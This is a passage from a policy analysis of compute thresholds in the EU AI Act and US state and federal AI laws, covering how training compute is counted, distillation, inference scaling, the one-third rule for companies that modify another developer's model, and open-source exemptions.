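| Everything, including the teacher's own training | 4.76 × 10^25 | Yes |

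The model has the same abilities in every row. Under the Commission's rules, the developer could bring the total below 10^25 by publishing the synthetic data, but this would also give competitors data that took a lot of computing to produce. It could instead use a smaller teacher. One with 100 billion active parameters would add only 0.6 × 10^24, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. A smaller teacher is also cheaper to run, so choosing one would not prove that the developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

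The permitted error is larger than the difference between these totals. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9.8 × 10^24, the true total could be from about 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25.

None of these totals reaches the American threshold. If every part of the training took ten times as much compute, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25 without the synthetic data, which is still below the threshold, and 1.16 × 10^26 with it, which is above. The American texts do not settle which figure is correct. A developer could argue that generating data is not part of the "training run", and a regulator could reply that the run would have been impossible without the data.

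### Who checks the figure

Developers count their own training compute. In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 1 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to about 30 AI companies and described this as a preliminary step, according to the Chinese-language article *EU AI Rules Face Pressure from Competition and Company Departures* (United Daily News).

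California doesn't require developers to include a compute figure in their transparency reports, and a developer that stays just under 10^26 operations doesn't have to publish a report at all, so outsiders often can't tell who is covered.

Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the figures developers declare from finding runs they haven't declared. For declared figures, they recommend requiring estimates from both formulas. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in a comparison of 23 estimates, so a much larger gap would justify questions. They would use the geometric mean as the official number. If one formula gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The Commission lets the developer choose a method, so a developer with both results could report the lower one if it honestly considered it accurate.

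Cloud companies could provide a more independent check, since their records show roughly how much computing each customer uses. Regulators could also require them to identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules, or keep a register of large computing clusters. These measures would also help find undeclared runs. But it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain cloud records, and much of the hardware is outside Europe. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may be the cheapest source of information about unreported runs.

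They also suggest looking for models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict. This could catch a false report, but it would also flag developers that had found a better training method or a good teacher model. An unusual result can therefore justify an inquiry but can't show cheating.

Outside researchers have less information than the companies do. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Meta published enough about Llama 3 for others to estimate the compute used in the main training stages. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI had to guess both the extra training compute and which earlier model OpenAI started from.

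Even with good information about the hardware, outsiders can only estimate training compute within a wide range. Suppose an outsider knows that a company ran 10,000 H100 chips for 21 days but not the utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. The estimate then runs from about 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so the outsider could not tell whether pre-training alone had passed the EU threshold. The range is wider if the company has not disclosed the number of chips or the training time either.

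### Simple rules or complete ones

A complete count would include all the compute that made the model more capable, but it would be very hard to produce. Developers would have to trace data sets through several generations of models, and the Commission would need a new rule for each new training method. Epoch AI points out that even a full list of operations would not show how much each one contributed, because compute spent on reasoning training can improve a model far more than the same amount of extra pre-training.

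More detail can also create new ways around the rule. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to prefer designs that meet it but defeat the purpose of the count. A definition can also distort useful research. If merging two models doubles the official compute but improves the result only slightly, developers near the threshold have a reason to avoid merging even when it is good engineering.

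*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes counting the compute that directly updates a model's parameters, plus compute for work closely tied to that model, without requiring detailed tracking of small items. It argues that thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, so moderate errors matter little. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper with the same title, similarly see compute as a way to pick out models for closer examination, with evaluations then informing what the developer must do.

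This is a good argument for a first filter, where a mistake near the threshold leads only to an unnecessary review or a late one. The EU's rebuttable presumption works partly as such a filter. Small differences in counting method matter more under the American thresholds, which are conclusive, yet the American texts contain much less guidance for developers on how to count. A short official list of what to include, with a stated margin of error, would remove much of the uncertainty without attempting a complete account.

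## Reaching the same capability with less training compute

A compute threshold can miss capable models even when training compute is counted perfectly, because developers can reach the same capability with less of it. They can train a model on a stronger model's output, find a better training method, or let the finished model run longer on each question. They have ordinary commercial reasons to do all three, since smaller models are cheaper to train and run.

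### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pre-training, the text provides only one right answer for each token the model predicts. After "The capital of Australia is", that answer is "Canberra". A teacher model provides more information because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana".

In distillation, the developer runs the same text through a teacher model and a student model, then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its predicted probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so the student needs less training to reach a given level of capability. A developer without access to the probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. Epoch AI classes this as training on synthetic data, although many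 people call both methods distillation. With either method, the student benefits from the compute used for the teacher, but the Commission's counting rules leave out most of that compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects measurements of how much compute a developer can save by reusing an existing model. The table combines three of the paper's examples with Epoch AI's figures for DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. The last two rows concern reinforcement learning. A "kickstarted" agent learns from trained teachers but can surpass them, and a "reincarnated" agent builds on an earlier agent's training.

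| Student | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Its teacher, BERT | 97% of the teacher's capability, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of its training compute |
| Language models in the MiniLLM experiments | Models trained without distillation | The same performance with 60% less compute |
| Kickstarted agent | An agent trained from scratch | The same performance in 9.58 times fewer steps, and a final performance 42.2% higher |
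| Reincarnated agents | The earlier agent | 10 to 15 times less compute to match it, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and recommend that regulators allow for this when they apply a threshold. Regulators might then treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as though its developer had used 2 × 10^26.

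The evidence for a tenfold saving in large language models is fairly weak. The 60% saving in the MiniLLM experiments, a factor of 2.5, is the only result in the table that compares language models at equal performance. The larger savings at equal performance come from reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite language models that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller student doesn't prove a tenfold saving unless it performs as well as its teacher. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. A flat tenfold adjustment would probably overstate the saving for many students.

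These experiments also predate models that reason at length and carry out long tasks, where a small loss of ability can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and its student 96% of the time, which is about 97% as often. If the task has 20 steps and every one must be right, the teacher succeeds about 82% of the time and the student about 44%. A student with "97% of the teacher's capability" on a test of short questions may therefore fall much further behind on long tasks.

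### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that reduces the compute needed for a given result. Developers can choose better data, find better ways to adjust the parameters or design models that learn faster. They can also train a small model, enlarge it and continue training, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

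The usual way to express this progress is as a yearly factor:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite earlier research estimating that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. A capability that now needs 10^26 operations would need 10^25 after about 3.3 years at the low end of that range, or about 15 months at the high end.

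Other estimates run from about 3 to as much as 60 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things. At 60, a tenfold reduction would take less than seven months. Researchers can hold the data fixed and measure how much less compute a new design needs to reach the same prediction error. Or they can compare released models and measure how soon one trained with less compute matches the previous year's best score. The second method also counts gains from better data, distillation and any tuning for the particular test, so it tends to give a higher figure. That figure is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but only if the test scores reflect real ability.

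Developers can also get more from the same compute by moving it to a different stage of training. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, training compute can fall from one leading model to the next even at a company that can afford more.

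### More work on each question

Inference is the use of a model after training. Every token a model generates takes compute, so a developer or user can use more compute by letting the model work longer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, where the model writes a longer chain of reasoning or revises its answer, from parallel scaling, where it makes many separate attempts and some procedure chooses among them.

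Majority voting is the simplest parallel method. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 25% of the time. Real attempts by one model also tend to share mistakes, which reduces the benefit. Extra inference therefore works best when the model is already fairly good at the task, or when someone can easily check the answers.

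Each further gain also takes more compute than the last. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ten times as much inference compute raises a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original amount.

Reasoning training and longer inference can have a large combined effect. Epoch AI compared two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which had both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from inference.

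As a rule of thumb, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example with the same ratio, in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. Nobody has measured this ratio for a particular frontier model, and it probably varies a good deal between tasks.

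Replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute overall only if the model answers few enough questions. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Each answer normally takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, so 100 to 1,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17. If this let the developer train with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26, the extra inference would use up the saving after roughly 500 million to 5 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. But someone who wanted only a few thousand answers, for instance to plan a cyberattack, would need almost no extra compute compared with the training run. The need for extra inference is therefore less of an obstacle to rare, serious misuse than to ordinary commercial use.

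Developers can also combine several models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers passed answers between six openly available models. The combination beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, although each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 operations. Winning on one test doesn't mean the combination was better in general.

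Training thresholds do not count the compute a finished model uses for inference. Ansari found no duty tied to inference in the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the revoked US executive order on AI or the UK's emerging frontier rules. New York's original RAISE Act came closer by requiring a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer tested whether someone could misuse a frontier model by running it with more computing resources. This requirement applied only to models already above the training threshold, and the amended law's list of required contents does not mention it.

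### Distilling one's own model, or a rival's

Companies routinely distill their own models. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium versions of Llama 4, according to Epoch AI. A company that owns the larger model can use that model's full output probabilities and doesn't break anyone's terms of service.

A company can also sell a distilled student model while keeping the teacher private. Harned imagines a company that trains a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and sells a student trained with less than that. He says this might fail under the AI Act, because the Commission can also assess a model's capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar scheme with an "incognito" teacher, and say its success would depend on how well regulators check for models that companies keep private.

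The American laws would cover only part of such an arrangement. Suppose a company with $8 billion in revenue trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally and sells a student model trained with 5 × 10^24. From 2027, New York would class the company as a large frontier developer because of the teacher. The company would have to publish a framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. But it would not have to produce a transparency report for the teacher, which it never deploys, or for the student, which is not a frontier model.

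A different company that distilled the same teacher would have no duties under New York's law unless it had trained a frontier model of its own. It might still breach its contract with the teacher's owner, and in 2026 two American developers said that such breaches were happening on a large scale.

In a February memo, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its models without permission over the past year (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). It called DeepSeek's efforts an attempt to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

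The same month, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and gave minimum figures for each:

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
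| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had extracted 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic's own list of accused laboratories had by then grown to seven.

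The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run Global Times either. In the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation was common throughout the industry.

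Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with it, said Anthropic had itself taken training data on a massive scale, according to Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'*. The hypocrisy complaint is about fairness and is irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies copied Claude.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but its public account does not include the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the matter. It has long supported limits on chip exports to China and says the findings justify them. The US advisory gives the general accusation some support from outside the industry.

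Even if the counts are all accurate, they don't show how much the copying helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.27% of the 12 trillion tokens in the pre-training example above. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could still be valuable in later stages of training, where a small amount of good data helps a lot. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, so those figures alone are weak evidence that Claude was the source of DeepSeek's progress. EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

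The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced on 5 August, targets extraction by foreign adversaries. Whether such a law applied would depend on who did the copying, so an American company that distilled its own model to the same capability would presumably be unaffected.

### The distillation clause in New York's original law

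The $5 million test for distilled models in New York's original law counted only the cost of compute for the distilled model's final training run, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). An earlier version of the bill had no minimum cost, so it would have included distilled models that cost a few hundred dollars to train.

At the 2024 prices Harned cites, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million to $10 million. The $5 million minimum therefore bought about 5 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under a tenth of the general threshold. As compute became cheaper, $5 million would have bought more of it, and the clause would have missed larger and larger student models.

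The definition of distillation included training on a teacher model's output as well as direct use of the teacher, but it covered only "supervised" learning, in which the student model learns from examples. A developer that used a teacher only to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause did not apply. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a student that copied only the teacher's programming skill might have fallen outside the definition.

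The teacher model had to have used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Developers often keep these figures secret, so a company distilling someone else's model might not have known whether the clause applied, and the state might have struggled to prove it did. A model distilled from a student model fell outside the clause and was covered only if it met the general threshold.

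The person test was a bigger limitation, because the original law placed its duties only on developers that passed its $100 million spending test. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the law. It would have needed to distil 17 such models before its spending passed $100 million. The clause would mainly have affected large laboratories that distilled their own models. They would have needed a safety protocol for each distilled model above the minimum, and the law would have barred them from deploying any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

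New York dropped the clause when the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole article. Governor Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her as objecting that the original imposed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill as a whole, so we can't tell from this whether she objected to covering distilled models.

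The new text counts compute used for "material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. A regulator could try to describe a student as a modified teacher, but that reading is strained when the student is a separate model with its own parameters.

### Why the largest training runs still matter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that the first model with a new capability usually needs more compute than later models that match it. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute spending, which would keep compute useful as a first filter.

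There are good reasons to expect this. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, which someone has to train first. The richest developers can also combine better training methods with larger training runs. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite growth in frontier training compute of four to five times a year. Together with efficiency gains of two to six times, this would give the leading developers the equivalent of 8 to 30 times as much compute each year. Extra inference also generally achieves more with a stronger model.

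Compute for reasoning training cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training. Once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The largest developers should then have an advantage in reasoning training too, and a model such as GPT-5 that used less compute than its predecessor may turn out to be a temporary departure from the trend toward more training compute.

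The defence is strongest for general ability. A smaller developer could still be first to a narrow capability, for example by combining several teachers or concentrating its training on one subject. Learning from teachers does not always produce a weaker result. The kickstarted agent outperformed an agent trained from scratch, although that experiment involved specific reinforcement learning tasks.

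Regulating the first model to reach a dangerous capability also achieves less once others can reach it with less compute. If a large model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may have to assess and report that risk. A distilled model that later acquires the same ability with 10^24 operations is no safer, but the American laws do not impose those duties on its developer. Regulators can learn from the original training run what smaller models will soon be able to do, but they would need some other legal power to act on that information.

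## Modifying another company's model

Many companies build products on a model that someone else trained. One might train it further on a few thousand examples of legal drafting, while another might run a long second stage of training that changes much of what the model can do. When two companies have worked on a model, lawmakers must decide which one has to test, document and report on it. The EU and the American states both use compute to decide, but they compare different amounts.

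### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

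The modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because many developers keep this secret. If it can't estimate the amount either, the threshold is a fixed amount instead of a third of the original model's training compute. The fixed amount is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

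The Commission chose a share because training on the same new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. A fixed figure would therefore be harder on companies that adapt large models. The draft guidelines used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Under the draft, the small company in the earlier example would have become a provider because it used 10^22 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model for legal work.

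It can also be unclear who is modifying the model. For example, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has let customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an option listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). The customer supplies the training examples, but the parameters stay on Amazon's systems. The Commission would assess such cases individually and thinks control of the parameters may be an important factor. A Bedrock customer is therefore less likely to count as the modifier than a company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own chips.

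### What the modifier owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it used to make those changes. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. Releasing the model as open source can remove some of these duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. A small difference in compute near the one-third threshold can therefore greatly change a company's duties. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that adds 2.9 × 10^25 has no provider duties for the modified model, while one that adds 3.1 × 10^25 has the heaviest duties in the Act.

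The European Commission expects that, for now, few modifications will turn the modifier into a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens only in "exceptional circumstances".

When a modification falls below the threshold, only the original provider has duties. The Commission justifies imposing systemic-risk duties on those who make large modifications on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how those changes would affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a lot to ask when anyone can download the model.

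### The "preceding foundation model"

California's definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes, counts the compute used for the original training run. It also counts the compute used for later work, including fine-tuning and other "material modifications", that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not specify whether the developer must have trained that earlier model itself.

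On a broad reading, the original training run counts no matter who did it. On a narrow reading, "the developer" is one company improving its own model, so another company's earlier training doesn't count. The broad reading fits the words better, because the definition describes how much compute a model took and does not limit the "preceding" model to the developer's own. But the text allows both readings, and a regulator or a court would have to decide between them.

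When a model is built from existing parameters, the European Commission's rules count the compute that produced those parameters toward the model's total. This affects a company that modifies another's model only once that company has become a provider.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act uses "substantial modification" where California has "material modifications". It defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the model's parameters, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model for the first time.

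This definition fits badly into a rule about counting compute. Releasing parameters takes no training compute. A model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so on a literal reading no change to it would count as a substantial modification. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would still count, because the bill lists them separately. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for which kinds of change qualify as substantial modifications, but the criteria need not cover whose compute counts.

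The definition is more useful for deciding when the original developer must reassess its model. A developer that opened a frontier model to outside fine-tuning might have to assess the risk and make a new disclosure before anyone else had changed the model.

### One case under both rules

Suppose company A trains a general text model with 9 × 10^25 operations. Company B, which is unrelated to A and has never trained a frontier model, obtains the parameters and trains the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the American threshold. But B's addition is only 22% of the original compute, and it would need to exceed a third, or 3 × 10^25 operations, to pass the European threshold.

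| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if B knows or can estimate A's compute | Provider, presumed systemic risk | Not a provider |
| EU, if B cannot know or estimate it | Provider, presumed systemic risk | Provider, presumed systemic risk |
| California and New York | Outside | Probably outside |
| Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's July text | Outside | Frontier developer if A's compute counts |

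In the EU, B's duties depend on whether it knows how much compute A used, although the modified model is equally risky either way. B has no duties if A tells it the number. If B can't estimate A's compute, it has the heaviest duties, because its addition is six times the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^24.

In the US, A's model is below the threshold when A finishes it. On the broad reading, the modified model is above the threshold, but B used only a fifth of the compute that would make it a frontier developer in California and New York, so there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act can more easily be read as counting A's compute when deciding whether B is a frontier developer. If B was one, it would have to produce transparency and incident reports, and it would have further duties if it was large.

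The European rule has a similar gap at a smaller scale. Suppose A's model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, passes the systemic-risk threshold, but B is not a provider because it has added only 31% of the original compute, just under the one-third figure in the rule. A never reached the threshold. If B added 3 × 10^24 instead, it would become a provider, A's compute would count towards its total, and it would have to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that B's smaller addition had changed the model significantly anyway.

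The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding together the compute of companies that modify a model one after another. Four unrelated companies could each add 2.5 × 10^25 to the 9 × 10^25 model. Together they would use more compute than the original developer, but none of them would pass a third of the original figure. Companies could also divide the stages by contract on purpose, which is a matter for anti-evasion rules.

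### Small changes with large effects

The share of compute measures how much training the modifier did, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. Suppose A's model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives the 9 × 10^25 operations in the example. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take 3 × 10^19 operations, or one three-millionth of the original compute. To pass the one-third threshold, a modifier would need to train on about a million times as many tokens.

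A small fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pre-training, in stages that can use very little compute, as with Llama 3 405B. The model still has the knowledge it gained in pre-training, so a modifier only has to weaken the refusals. This takes little compute, although the number of examples needed will vary between models.

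Some developers try to make safeguards tamper-resistant, so that they survive further training. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no such safeguards on several models with fully public parameters, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family.

Adding a specialised skill takes more compute, but it can still take well under a third of the compute used to train the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. One of the families, Minerva, was fine-tuned on mathematics. In every case, fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute. They conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks.

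General ability seems to change more slowly. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that the US count fine-tuning towards its threshold when it exceeds 15%. The executive order that set the threshold, since revoked, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A 15% test for modifiers would include company B but would still miss a specialised fine-tune like Minerva.

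The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero made the model much better at mathematics with about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek was working on its own model, but if another company had done the same work, the work would have fallen below the Commission's one-third threshold.

The one-third threshold can also be too strict. A company might use 40% of the original training compute to teach a model Finnish and Estonian without making it noticeably more dangerous. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but its guidelines include no measurements to support the one-third figure.

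California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a different test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Company B would have escaped this test too, because it used less compute and A's model was below the bill's general threshold of 10^26. The bill did at least address smaller changes. Pistillo and Villalobos note that its separate category of "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies and copies with less fine-tuning.

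### When the rights to a model change hands

A company can also sell a model outright. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so the seller remains a frontier developer after giving up control of the model, and a buyer that does no training does not become one. If the seller then closes, nobody may have a duty to report an incident. Buying the whole company is simpler, because the developer continues to exist under a new owner.

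The European Commission treats a developer as the provider of its model even if it only supplies the model to another company in the EU. The seller could therefore be the provider even if the buyer offers the model to the public. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into its own product and sells that product there becomes the provider, however little it has changed the model.

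A sale could also affect whether the one-third rule applies, because the rule does not cover a provider's own later training. If B bought all the rights to A's model and replaced A as provider, B's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as further work on the same model, and B would have the provider's duties, which it does not have as an outside modifier. Lawmakers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating that the duties pass to whoever acquires full rights in a model.

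### The burden on small adapters

A much lower threshold would cover a very large number of companies. In earlier wording quoted by PYMNTS, the Commission called the treatment of modifiers "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", because so many organisations and individuals modify other developers' models.

There are far fewer original models to oversee than modified ones. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Commission's 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be. Each could have hundreds of modified versions. If every company that modified a model had to evaluate it for catastrophic risk, a firm with five employees might need outside experts to show that its customer-service chatbot can't help anyone build a weapon. Regulators would receive thousands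 of nearly identical reports.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, since versions of the same base model often behave alike. This would spare most small developers who adapt another company's model. But some versions behave differently, and regulators most need to know about those without safeguards.

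A narrower duty would fit the risk better. It could apply only to people who remove safeguards from the most capable models or train those models in a dangerous skill. Most small companies and individuals who adapt models do neither, so they would have little to do. The duty would work best against companies that sell modified models openly and have something to lose. It would do much less to stop someone from downloading a model, removing its safeguards and using it privately. In that case, the original developer's decision to release the parameters matters more than any rule for modifiers.

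## Open-weight release and open-source exemptions

A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, gives up control over who uses the model and how they change it. The EU's AI Act nevertheless gives some of these developers lighter duties than developers who keep their models private, but the American laws do not.

### What the EU exempts

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the law as amended to July 2026, lists the documents that every provider of a general-purpose model must normally produce. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. An open-source release removes some of these duties unless the model has systemic risk.

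| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies building the model into products | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
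| Risk evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Does not apply, open or closed | Applies |

The reasoning behind the exemption is that open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes a model has already been fairly transparent about it. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers still have duties on both.

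According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the heavier duties. Those duties are meant to find and reduce dangers, and publishing the weights does not do either.

A closed model without systemic risk doesn't need a risk evaluation either. A capable open model therefore avoids the Act's safety duties mainly by staying below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the open-source exemption only reduces its paperwork.

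The EU AI Act treats finished products separately. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that open-source AI systems, such as complete chatbots, fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under its transparency rules.

### The conditions for the exemption

The provider must use a free and open-source licence, publish certain information and not charge for the model. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines how it interprets each condition.

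The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or share their own versions on similar terms. It may also ban uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

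The provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture, and instructions for use that cover its capabilities and limitations, but doesn't have to publish the training data. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls this a minimalist definition of open source, because it doesn't guarantee that others could reproduce the model.

A provider loses the open-source exemption if it charges for the model, even indirectly. Indirect charges include requiring users to buy support to run the model, or offering the model only on the provider's own site with a fee or advertising. A provider also loses the exemption if it collects personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. It may still sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version with more features.

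The Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model. If a company publishes a basic version and sells a much stronger one from the same run, the guidelines don't explain whether both are exempt. The better reading is that only the published version is, because the exemption depends on releasing the parameters.

### Three licences

Developers released the three models below under quite different terms, although people often call all of them "open".

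| Licence | Model | Relevant term | Likely result |
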